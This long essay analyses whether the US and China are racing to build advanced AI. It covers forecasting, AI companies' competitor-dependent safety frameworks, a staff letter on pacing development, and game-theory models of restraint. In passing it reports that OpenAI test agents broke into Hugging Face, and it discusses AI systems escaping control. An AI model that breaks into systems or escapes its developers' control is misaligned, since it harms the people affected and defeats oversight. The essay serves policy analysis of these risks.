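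Chinese engineers, in her account, made a different mistake. They assumed their American counterparts shared their mix of technological idealism and business sense, and were furious to find that some of them believed in a new Cold War. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Americans who want to stay ahead of China have often used the same comparison, with themselves as the Allies.

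Chinese officials still had grounds for suspicion. Amodei had openly asked for measures to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Amodei's company competes with Chinese open models. Days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. In November the American government restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, one of the measures Amodei had asked for. Chinese officials were wrong to take his essay as the American government's view, but they were close to right about where part of its policy was heading.

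Trump made a similar mistake about his critics at home. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote on Monday, and "the only one that is happy about it is China". The supposed conspirators included people with opposite aims, such as local campaigners trying to stop data centres and Amodei, whose company needs a great many of them. Beijing did not look happy either, as its foreign ministry, its commerce ministry and a leading state newspaper had all criticised the essay by the end of that Monday.

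Trump's worry that China would benefit from an American slowdown also had some basis, and Amodei shares it. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* (2026). Trump ignored Amodei's answer, which is to slow down only as far as the American lead allows. Vice President JD Vance was more measured, accepting that AI brings risks but suspecting the companies' motives. He compared their requests for regulation to a Trojan horse, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power* (2026).

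None of this proves what either government privately believed. *Global Times* writes for the public, and Trump was defending an unpopular building programme less than two months before congressional elections. Public accusations can still mislead the other side, because analysts in Beijing have to decide whether "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a strategy or a slogan, and analysts in Washington have to decide the same about "hegemony".

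### What reduces error

The best-supported remedy is to write down forecasts, with dates and probabilities, and check them later. From 2011 to 2015 a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning team, found that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent, and that working in teams improved it further. Wohlstetter's comparison supports the remedy in a different way, since he could expose a decade of low forecasts only because defence secretaries had published numbers.

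Unlike most of the tournament's questions, "Is China racing to superintelligence?" will not have a clear answer within a year or so. Officials can break it into narrower questions that will, and forecast, for example, whether Beijing will transfer Alibaba's chips to a national project by the end of 2027. They should also write down beforehand which answer would count against their view. On 12 September, an analyst in Beijing who thought Amodei's essay reflected American policy could have predicted that the White House would endorse it, and the prediction would have failed within a day.

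Formal methods of analysis have a weaker record. In one popular technique, analysts list several explanations and mark each piece of evidence for or against them. When David Mandel and colleagues (2018) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, those trained in the technique were no more accurate than the others. Averaging several analysts' judgements helped more. This takes little effort, provided the analysts form their views separately before they meet.

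The best-known attempt to use competing teams as a safeguard against misjudgment went badly. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, gave outside experts the agencies' secret data and let them write rival estimates of Soviet strength and aims, an exercise that became known as Team B. Its most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. The charge had some merit, since forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had been too low. But the organisers had deliberately picked panel members who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agencies did, and no team argued that the agencies were too alarmed.

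Team B forecast that the Soviet Union might have 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that the navy might therefore have already deployed one that nobody had noticed. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence for a secret Chinese superintelligence project would count as evidence that Beijing had hidden it well. Members leaked the panel's conclusions to the press, and official estimates grew more alarming. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agencies had overestimated the pace of Soviet missile modernisation for more than a decade.

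Two other panels, on air defence and missile accuracy, drew less criticism, probably because they had narrower questions that could be answered with evidence. A better version for AI would have one team argue that China is racing and another argue that it is not, give both the same data, and require each to make forecasts that could be proved wrong. The members should believe what they argue, because in experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than people told to play devil's advocate.

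Jervis also argued in his 1976 book that governments should not let anyone's job or reputation depend on one view of a rival. This is hard to arrange, and the evidence for his advice is mostly historical. Vance and Weinberger held opposite views of the Soviet Union, and both kept defending them long after they left office.

Leaders will keep trusting their own impressions of one another, so their advisers need some protection against a persuasive host. Before a summit, advisers could list what Xi would say if he wanted restraint and what he would say if he were racing and wanted to hide it. If a statement appears on both lists, hearing him say it in person should not change anyone's estimate of his intentions.

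## How AI companies judge one another and shape what governments believe

Governments get much of their information about frontier AI from the companies that build it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know what their unreleased models can do, and few officials could find out without their help. Foreign governments also treat the companies' conduct as evidence of national policy, as Beijing did with Amodei's September essay. The companies have a financial stake in what governments conclude, because a government that believes it is in a race may help build data centres, drop safety rules or ban chip sales to China.

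### What companies can see of each other

Companies know more about their competitors than most officials do, but their knowledge is patchy. Engineers can test a competitor's model the day it comes out. Analysts can estimate its compute from chip orders, building permits and power contracts. Staff carry knowledge from one company to another. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Memos also leak, including one from December 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over competition from Google.

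Outsiders can't see an AI company's unreleased models, its failed experiments, or how carefully it tests what it builds. One of the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. A competitor judging how well OpenAI controlled its models would have needed information that OpenAI did not yet have.

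Fear of competitors has shaped the industry from the start. In a 2015 email that later became public in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Some OpenAI researchers later became alarmed at how fast the company was progressing and left to start Anthropic. The founders of both companies wanted to make AI safer, but each new company also added a competitor for the others to keep up with.

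### Safety rules that depend on competitors

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add when a model has them. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI added a clause of this kind in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

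In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that, if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders think that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

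The February change was less abrupt than it looked. As an Anthropic employee points out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, earlier versions of the policy already let the company revise important commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

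These clauses make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a competitor's model will already help anyone make a biological weapon, another company's refusal to help prevents little harm. But each AI that might escape its developer's control adds a new danger, even if other companies are already running dangerous systems. A company that relaxed its controls because a competitor had done so would therefore increase the overall risk of loss of control.

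Such clauses can also let one company's mistaken belief weaken safeguards at both. Suppose companies A and B both have a clause like OpenAI's, and both have safeguards that deserve 8 out of 10. A tests B's new model, finds that it answers some dangerous questions, and rates B's safeguards at 4. But B relies mainly on monitoring accounts and banning users who misuse the model, and A cannot see these measures. A lowers its own safeguards to 5, believing they are still better than B's. B sees this and lowers its own to 6. Both companies are now less safe, even though B judged A's safeguards accurately.

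OpenAI's conditions would make this less likely, since A would have to confirm its suspicion and a public announcement would give B a chance to correct it. But B might be reluctant to explain its monitoring in detail, because that would help people evade it.

Anthropic's promise to delay could also fail because it applies only if Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic overestimated OpenAI's unreleased models, it might conclude that it was not in the lead and had no duty to wait. If every company made the same promise and overestimated its rivals, no company would think it was leading, so none would delay.

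### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later, but were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

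The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Staff of Musk's company xAI were absent from the signatories. These shares are too small to show what most employees think, but senior researchers signed in much larger proportions.

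The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious ones, so the companies want a neutral body to check that everyone follows the same rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also reports a fear of losing the lead in AI to China. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, also mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle.

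Companies have since shown that they can slow down alone for a while. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI in August paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic's training delay followed in November. But each decision affected only part of the company's work, so the two are little evidence of whether either company could sustain a long, general slowdown.

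The letter left the next step to Washington. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to act first by immediately agreeing on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). If the companies and the government wait for each other, neither will build the tools in time.

### Who promoted the idea of a race

*When the Chips Are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces the idea of an AI race with China from 2017 to 2025, examining who promoted it and which policies they wanted. One of the four researchers describes the findings in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

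China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 alarmed American technology and defence circles. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

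Military suppliers made the same argument for larger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Between 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion.

Under President Joe Biden, people who expected AGI soon used the idea of a race to argue for restricting China's access to chips. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the US government introduced broad controls in October 2022. Under Trump, officials and companies used the same idea to argue for selling American technology widely and removing rules at home. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen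 Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

People have therefore used the idea of a race to justify both restricting and selling chips, so accepting that China is racing does little to help an official choose between the two policies.

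A history of this kind can show that a belief was useful to the people who spread it. It is weaker evidence that they caused officials to hold it, because Chinese plans and American military planners were also pushing officials in that direction. Some direct testimony comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, who has said, according to Responsible Statecraft, that officials who favour regulation start talking about the need to beat China once he brings it up. But he has an interest in sounding persuasive, and such appeals can fail, as Altman's did with the official who dismissed his claim.

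Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his earlier argument that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. His view fits the evidence about China's government, but "fiction" is too strong given the stated ambitions of several Chinese companies.

Talk of a race also affects debate inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

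### How narrow interests can mislead a country

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explained why great powers so often expand until they provoke other countries into uniting against them. One part of his explanation is that interested groups can mislead a whole government. A shipbuilder gains a great deal from a larger navy, while each taxpayer loses only a little, so the shipbuilder works harder to influence policy. Such groups often have close ties to officials, and they hold information that few others can check. Since asking openly for profit would persuade nobody, they argue that the country is in danger.

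Groups with different aims then support each other's demands, a practice called logrolling. In Germany before 1914, landowners wanted grain tariffs, which angered Russia, while heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. Each group accepted the other's programme, and Germany made more enemies than either had wanted. Snyder also found that leaders could come to believe the exaggerations they or their predecessors had used to win support.

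AI companies have the private information that Snyder describes, since outsiders can seldom check what they say about unreleased models. There is also some logrolling, because data-centre builders, military contractors and opponents of regulation can all support a programme for beating China that gives each of them something. But Snyder expected the most dangerous myths to arise in countries where a few groups dominated the debate, as in Germany, and thought open debate in a democracy could usually expose such myths. American AI companies disagree in public about chips and safety rules, which should make exaggeration easier to catch.

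### When an interested party is right

A company can profit from a warning that is true. During the missile gap, the US Air Force wanted more missiles and gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower estimates that were much closer to the truth. All three services had an interest in the answer. Kennedy could have concluded from this that he should be careful with all of their figures, but not which of them was right.

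The same caution applies to chips. The tighter controls that Anthropic called for in *2028* would weaken its Chinese competitors. Nvidia would benefit from selling to those competitors, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he did not think it mattered in the end who got there first. David Sacks warned that the United States would lose its place as the leading country if it lost the AI race, but he wanted to let Nvidia sell China all but its latest generation of chips. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds those two positions hard to reconcile. Sacks defends the sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Officials can test that claim by checking whether companies that get American chips buy fewer Chinese ones.

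Some companies have asked for limits on themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing of powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Compulsory testing could also protect large companies from smaller competitors that would find it harder to afford. But the government could block Anthropic's own products too, so Anthropic's support for the proposal deserves more weight than a general warning about China.

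Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* sensibly notes that some people in both countries sincerely believe the two are in a race. Sincere people can also have a financial interest, and an official who spends months looking for hidden motives may never check whether there is a race.

Chinese leaders also have to allow for self-interest in the advice they receive. Huawei gains if Beijing believes that foreign chips are too unreliable to depend on, while laboratories that train on Nvidia's chips lose. Chinese officials say publicly that the country has no interest in importing American chips. Chinese analysts privately admit that the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without them, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. An American official who relied on the public statements would underestimate how much chip controls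 hurt these companies.

### Getting independent information

Governments need ways to check what companies tell them. The Institute for Progress's assessment of the July letter points out that the signatories gave no specific evidence for their claims, and that open letters and companies' private studies are not enough to evaluate them. For example, Anthropic's Mythos models appeared to set a new, faster trend in AI progress in the company's own tests, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A government that saw only Anthropic's results might have concluded that it had much less time to act.

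The Institute for Progress recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly. That is a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend, but enough to employ people who can run their own tests and notice when a company has chosen one that makes its model look good. The testers would still need access to models that companies use only internally, because outsiders know least about those.

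As well as requiring companies to report serious incidents, Congress could protect employees who reveal dangers. Employees often know about a problem long before an outside tester could find it. They can be wrong or have grudges, so officials would need to check their reports too. It is a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something important, but not to exaggerate China's progress in a newspaper advertisement. Officials could therefore put important questions to companies formally instead of relying on speeches and opinion articles.

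The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to get better at collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI, and the Commerce Department to track where American chips go. Both measures would give officials evidence about Chinese progress that did not come from American companies competing with Chinese ones. A company that asks for help against a Chinese rival should have to state which facts its request depends on, so that the agencies can check them.

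Officials can also use the companies' disagreements, for example by asking Nvidia to find weaknesses in Anthropic's estimates of Chinese computing power and asking Anthropic to do the same with Nvidia's. This would work less well on questions where the companies share an interest, such as whether the country needs more data centres. For those, officials would need advice from people who do not sell AI or chips.

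Some useful evidence is already public. AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, and in its five-year plan of March 2026 China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A ministry with a few staff who read Chinese well can find this out without asking any company. Smaller governments could share the cost of such work, and the Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop testing skills together. Their combined findings would help governments that now learn about China mainly from Washington and about American AI mainly from the companies selling it.

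## When restraint pays: the payoffs and the odds that the rival is racing

Even with good independent information, officials would have to decide how strong a suspicion justifies racing. Suppose they put the chance that China is racing to AGI at 30 per cent. Whether they should race too depends on how much they would gain by arriving first, how much danger the hurry would add, and what their own caution could still achieve if China did race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how to combine these quantities, but their values have to be estimated separately.

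### RAND's model of the race

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built one of the simplest models of such a race in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. Both countries keep working towards AGI even at the baseline pace, so restraint in this model means declining to speed up at the expense of safety, not pausing.

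The country that develops the technology first receives A. The other receives B, a smaller benefit from using the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of an uncontrolled AI, misuse or war.

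A country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first by 0.5 − x, whatever its rival does. Being first is worth A − B more than being second, so the gain from accelerating is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The type of game depends on whether g is larger than c.

Abraham and colleagues don't assign values to these quantities, so the figures here are only illustrative. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, then g is 0.2 × 80, or 16. Each country can then expect the following.

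| Situation | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether the other holds back (66 instead of 60) or accelerates too (50 instead of 34). So both accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. A promise of restraint is worth little here, because each country would want to break it even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

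When c is 25, the game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each country does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 60 and accelerating yields 51. If the rival accelerates, holding back yields 19 and accelerating yields 35. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so each country needs enough confidence that the other will hold back before it does the same.

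A game with a single choice exaggerates the temptation to cheat, because real governments can respond to what a rival does. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, and both accelerate from the next round on. If holding back and accelerating earn the same returns until AGI arrives, a country that cheats collects the gain g only if AGI arrives before the other responds, but it bears the cost c either way. Their equations then imply that restraint holds if c is larger than g multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. With c at 10 and g at 16, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, but the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint if that chance is below 62.5 per cent.

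A round here is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond to it. If AI began to improve so quickly that a few months could settle the race, the threat of retaliation would lose most of its deterrent effect. A country might also accelerate, even when AGI was a long way off, if hurried development earned far more money each year than careful development.

### How likely the rival has to be to race

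The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' paper imply what a government should do when it is unsure of its rival's choice. The paper does not work this out, so the thresholds from here on are calculated from its payoffs. Let q be the probability that the rival accelerates. Accelerating brings the gain g whatever the rival does. It adds the loss c only if the rival is holding back, because if the rival is accelerating, both countries will lose c anyway. Restraint is therefore better when (1 − q)c is larger than g, which means q is below 1 − g/c.

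For c = 25 the threshold is 36 per cent, and for c = 40 it is 60 per cent. Officials who put the chance that China is racing at 30 per cent should hold back in both cases. If they put it at 50 per cent, they should hold back only if c is 40.

Governments can raise this threshold by reducing the advantage of arriving first. If the winner shared the benefits so that arriving first was worth 80 and arriving second 40, g would fall to 8 and the threshold for c = 25 would rise to 68 per cent. Even the prisoner's dilemma at c = 10 would become a trust dilemma, though with a threshold of only 20 per cent. Offsetting also helps, because a country that can live safely with a rival's AGI has less to lose by coming second. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, A − B is already smaller than supporters of racing assume. Safety measures that barely slow development help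 too, because they raise x.

### Whose haste causes the disaster

In RAND's model, both countries suffer the full loss as soon as either accelerates, even if the cautious one reaches AGI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest models of an AI race, instead assumes that only the first AGI matters, so the loss occurs only if the winner accelerated.

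The change has two opposite effects. Racing becomes more tempting when the rival is holding back, because a country that races alone now brings about the cost only 70 per cent of the time. The careful rival wins the other 30 per cent. For c = 25, the threshold drops from 36 to 15 per cent. But restraint now helps against a rival that races, because it preserves a 30 per cent chance that the careful country wins and nobody bears the cost. When c is above about 53, so that 0.3c is larger than 16, restraint is better even if the rival is certain to race. At c = 60, for example, a careful country facing a racer has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 0 if it also races.

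Each hurried project may also add its own danger, for instance because its models might escape before anyone reaches AGI. Abraham and colleagues mention that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If each adds a separate harm of c, restraint is better whenever c is larger than g, whatever the rival does. The table gives the probability of a race below which a country should hold back.

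| Cost c | Either country's haste brings the full cost | Only the winner's haste matters | Each country's haste adds its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Always race | Always race | Always race |
| 25 | 36% | 15% | Always hold back |
| 40 | 60% | 75% | Always hold back |
| 60 | 73% | Always hold back | Always hold back |

These assumptions matter because they determine what a country's caution can still prevent after its rival has started to race. In RAND's version, caution can prevent nothing at that point, so the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision and the country has only the prize to consider.

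Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a bleaker theory around this. If a disaster would hurt both countries equally whichever of them caused it, the harm appears on both sides of each country's calculation and cancels out. Making the disaster worse then deters no one and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational countries deploy an AI although they expect to lose by it. Tan contrasts this with RAND's model, which describes countries that have not yet begun to race. Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating, which amounts to setting q in the threshold at 100 per cent.

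Tan's conclusion depends on ruin being equally likely whatever the second country does. If restraint leaves even a modest chance that a careful project finishes first, or removes one source of accidents, it makes ruin less likely. Restraint is then the better choice if ruin would be bad enough.

The right assumption depends on the danger a government has in mind. For war, RAND's version is plausible, because one hurried project might be enough to provoke an attack. The winner-only version fits a superintelligence powerful enough to stop anyone else from building another. For AI systems that escape control before AGI, the separate-costs version seems closest. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm without anyone having won a race, and a Chinese project run the same way would have been an additional danger.

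*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's precautions count for more. Safety in the model depends on both countries, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. A country that expects to lose also has less reason to prevent a disaster, because it values the rival's success less than its own. The paper's result differs from the last column of the table because the model divides one danger between the two countries, while the table gives each country a full danger of its own.

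### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

In expecting any early treaty to fail, Aschenbrenner treats the race as something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma, because a race would be so dangerous that neither country would want to start one if it trusted the other to hold back. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. With those figures, a government should hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival is racing, which is why they think even far from perfect inspections could be good enough.

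That threshold is very forgiving because of the figures chosen. A supporter of racing would say that being the only one to race is worth much more than 2, since the point is to win. The arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement, which is about how large the first-mover advantage is and how dangerous it would be to hurry.

In most other models, too, the danger from AI determines whether restraint pays. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the likely result. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of attacking first makes the outcome worse, but adding the growing risks of misuse and loss of control could make cooperation possible.

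In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) is not. When it is middling, both are equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed is not. Faster safety research also favours pacing, because the leader doesn't have to wait as long. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

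Even if the race is a trust dilemma, a government should not necessarily hold back. If racing is the better choice once the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 15 per cent, a government that is only mildly suspicious would race, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's label is encouraging mainly because, in a trust dilemma, better information about the rival could change the government's decision.

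### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the possibility that one country is ahead, which RAND's model leaves out. Each country can race or pause. The outcome depends on the gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, how much of the prize the winner keeps, how uncertain the technology is, and how the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence compares with the value of winning safely. Different combinations of these factors produce four kinds of world.

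| World | Stable result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | A catastrophe would be so costly that racing is not worth it |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each would pause if it were confident that the other would |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |

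Their formulas show how much the gap matters. Suppose two countries are equal, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on their scale). Both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. They are in the Trust world from 1.6 to 8.9, and both pause above that. If one country instead has a lead that would let it win 88 per cent of the time when both behave alike, there is no Trust world. Both race below about 1.4, the leader pauses while the laggard races between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above 3.6.

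A clear lead makes it easier for the leader to stop, but the rival may hurry while the leader waits. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that this danger depends on hostility. In the model, a country that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology, provided that it is weak or the rivalry is only moderately hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds, and those who were losing took more risks. This is weak evidence about governments, which have advisers and far more to lose than volunteers in a game.

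Greater uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier in this model, because a government that doubts whether cutting corners will bring victory has less reason to cut them. If the equal countries are twice as unsure, they leave the Preemption world once the loss from a catastrophe reaches about 0.8 times the value of a safe win, and both pause once it exceeds 2.2 times that value.

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 per cent. Roussel and colleagues therefore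 had to use judgement to choose a figure within this range, and the surveys did not cover how much of the danger a pause would remove.

The 15 per cent risk from racing is also tied to how much speed a country gains, because in the model both depend on the precautions it gives up. If the risk were 5 per cent instead, equal countries would leave the Preemption world only once a catastrophe was 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times. But both would pause for certain above 5.2 times, down from 8.9, because a country that gives up fewer precautions also gains less speed. A government that thinks a race could be fast without being very dangerous, or dangerous without being much faster, cannot apply these results directly.

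Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move countries towards a pause. Their evidence is mostly Western and from 2023 to 2025, including open letters, American polls and President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on returning to office. The warnings from Xi and *Qiushi* in 2026 are better evidence about China, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has slowed its companies.

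### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that two rivals can be less safe when each knows how far the other has got. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest score, skill minus precautions, builds the first AI, and its precautions set the odds that the AI is safe.

Their formulas give the risk of disaster for two teams that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, when the range of skill is twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution. If neither team knows even its own skill, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own skill, the risk is 33 per cent. If each knows both teams' skill, the risk is 42 per cent.

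Knowledge of the teams' positions is harmful here because a team can see when dropping precautions would help it win. A team that discovers its rival just behind it has a strong reason to drop some precautions, and so does the rival. Without that knowledge, a team that dropped precautions would accept a certain loss of safety for an unknown improvement in its chances. But when hostility is lower and skill matters less, full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own position, although complete ignorance is still safest.

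Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, which usually plays a part in real research, and find that public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and countries that are close gain less from cutting corners because a small lead no longer guarantees victory. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when a race is highly decisive, meaning that small differences in performance largely determine who wins. In their main example, it becomes more dangerous at about the point where a country with an even chance of winning could raise that chance to 65 per cent by giving up a tenth of all possible precautions.

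Historical cases illustrate this. During the supposed missile gap, honest information would have shown the Americans that they were ahead. Sputnik was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a regional race. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how often they operate. The satellite race also differs from an AI race in that a failed launch did not endanger the world.

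In AI, the temptation to cut corners depends largely on how predictable progress is. If more chips reliably produce a better model, a small advantage in resources may decide the race, and published estimates that put China a few months behind could encourage both sides to cut corners. If the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet, the same estimates are less dangerous.

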